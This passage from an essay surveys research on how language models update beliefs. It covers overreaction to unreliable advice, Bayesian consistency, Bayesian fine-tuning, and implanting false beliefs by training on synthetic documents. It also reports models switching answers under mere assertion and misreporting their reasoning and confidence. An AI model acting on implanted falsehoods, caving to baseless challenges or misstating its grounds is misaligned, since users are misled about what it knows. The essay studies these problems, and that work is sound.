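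Opposing advice influenced Gemma too much. When Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, opposing advice shifted its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice shifted it by about the right amount. An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have no effect. But when this adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed its answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%. When the adviser was 70% accurate, this threshold rose to 96%. With that adviser, a model that starts at 90% confidence should fall only to about 79% and keep its answer, but Gemma usually switched.

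GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old models, also stuck to answers that were visible in their context. Copying alone doesn't explain this. On a simple task about even numbers, researchers replaced Gemma's correct first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found a similar mixture in medicine. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they made the patient's breathing measurements much worse, the estimate rose by 45 points, and when they made them much better, it fell by 26. Smaller changes had smaller effects, and adding irrelevant details had none. This is close to how a model that responds to reasons would behave, except that the estimate moved more when the measurements got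 worse.

But when the researchers kept the measurements the same and changed the model's supposed earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, its new estimate rose by 26 points. These supposed estimates were arbitrary, whereas a genuine one can be useful because it may summarise information that is no longer visible. Yet even when the model saw its own genuine earlier estimates, its predictions got worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. Telling the model to consider the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier figure, didn't get it to update reliably.

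Although the model responded in the right direction, it predicted outcomes poorly. Given one case that ended with a ventilator and one that didn't, it would have ranked them correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Comparing revisions with Bayes' rule

A fairer test may be whether a model revises its opinion as its own assumptions require. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used competing statements, such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same statement about Shakespeare. They measured how much more likely each model rated a remark about preferring social observers when it followed the Austen statement rather than the Shakespeare one. Then they put the remark first and measured how far the model shifted towards Austen.

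The expected and actual shifts correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74 in the models described in detail, and larger models generally did better. All of them made only about 30 to 48% of the expected shift. Gemma's overreaction to advice doesn't contradict this, because a passing remark about reading is very different from being told that an adviser disagrees. The models that shifted too little had also only been pretrained, and had no more than about 15 billion weights. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, these models had no beliefs, and their departures from Bayes' rule weren't irrational.

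Developers can train models to update their beliefs better. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. A version trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. A version trained on the flights the user really wanted agreed with it 69% of the time, and the untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Copying the assistant worked better than learning the right answers, even though the assistant was sometimes wrong, presumably because the assistant's guesses reflected what the evidence supported so far.

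The researchers also decoded the user's preferences from each model's activations. The model trained on the right answers encoded more information about those preferences than it used in its recommendations. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it was more receptive than reactive, at least if encoding information counts as recognising a reason.

### Well defended and badly grounded

Everything so far concerns evidence that a model can read in the conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, worked on beliefs in the weights. They trained models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F when the usual temperature is 350°F. Then they measured how deeply each model had absorbed the claim:

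- **Generality:** whether it used the claim in related tasks. To estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, for instance, a model may need to consider how long an oven lasts at that temperature.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survived criticism, debate and longer reasoning.
- **Internal representation:** whether the network represented the claim as it represents things it learned in ordinary training.

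Training on synthetic documents often succeeded on all three. Putting the claim in the prompt also led a model to use it in related tasks, but the model tended to drop it when another model argued against it or when the researchers asked for a critique. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it. In one example, Qwen3-32B produced nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning and still recommended 450°F. Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, was much more brittle. A classifier trained to separate implanted truths from implanted falsehoods could still identify most of the false claims, except for some about plausible recent events.

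The model that recommends 450°F has a belief by the working definition, since it asserts the claim and relies on it across contexts. It can also defend the belief, but its grounds are terrible, because someone made up the documents it learned from. The model is like the woman who learned her capitals from an uncle who makes things up. Its earlier belief about 350°F also came from training documents, and a model can't look back at either set to see which was made up.

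A belief can be robust in this sense and still meet Flores's requirement of being open to evidence, as long as the challenges it survives don't include good evidence against it. A good baker who knows that cakes bake at 350°F would rightly hold out against a clever debater. To test whether the implanted belief responds to evidence, an experimenter could describe a careful trial in which cakes burned at 450°F and came out well at 350°F. The experimenter could also tell the model that someone had fabricated its documents about cakes, and check whether it became less confident about cakes but not about bread. If neither made any difference under any conditions, Flores would say that the model didn't believe the claim.

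The brittle claims suggest that a model's other knowledge provides some protection. A false law of gravity conflicts with much of physics, while hardly anything else depends on the temperature of a cake. But users most need that protection for isolated, plausible claims that they have no other way to check, and those are the claims on which it fails.

### Are models already weakly reasons-responsive?

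According to Sekatskaya, current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, because they have to weigh considerations that no fixed rule can settle. For example, a model asked to assess a friend's mediocre novel must balance honesty and kindness. This is suggestive, but the model might do so because its training data contains reviews with the same balance. The experiments on belief are better evidence, because when researchers changed a reason, the answer changed too.

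The research on conflicting answers that Singh and colleagues re-examined also provides some evidence of a mechanism inside the network. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) attributed false claims to sources such as an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post. The wording of the prompt, including the source it cited, changed how strongly Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B represented each competing answer. Strengthening one answer's representation steered the model's final answer towards it in 67 to 85% of attempts, so these representations evidently helped to produce the answers. They may not be beliefs, however, because a network may represent "New York" strongly just because the user has mentioned it.

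So the weak claim is probably true of many current models, but it doesn't establish much. One suitable situation is enough to satisfy the definition, and even a model that gave in to every challenge would change its answer when the challenger had a good reason. To trust a model's answers, we need it to regularly distinguish challenges backed by good reasons from those that aren't. The small Llama models fail badly by that standard. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested do better, but they still adopt wrong answers when a user merely asserts them.

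Flores's defenders might say that training has masked a real capacity, but Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume this. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it was no longer reluctant to change that answer, but it followed advice that was no more reliable than a coin toss.

### Responding to a reason without reporting it

A model can respond to reasons and still misreport them, because the two abilities need different connections in the network. Evidence has to affect the answer for the model to respond to it, and that effect also has to influence the explanation for the report to be accurate. In the addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended on the two numbers, as it should, but its account of carrying the 1 was wrong.

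Reports of confidence can be wrong in the same way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' stated estimates of an opponent's strategy with the estimates implied by their activations. In the early rounds of a game, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as a conversation went on, even when its accuracy was steady or rising. A user who asked how sure it was could conclude that her evidence had weakened its belief, when only the length of the conversation had changed.

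The reverse is also possible. Gael might realise that he thinks the bridge is dangerous only because he is afraid of heights. He could explain this accurately, accept that engineers have found the bridge safe, and still think it is dangerous.

A model could be in his position if its developers taught it a false claim about cakes and, separately, a true label for the claim's source. If a user asked why it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it might correctly say that it learned this from documents that researchers had invented. She would naturally take that as a retraction. But the training need not have connected the label to the claim, and the model might still tell her to set the oven to 450°F the next time she asked for a recipe.
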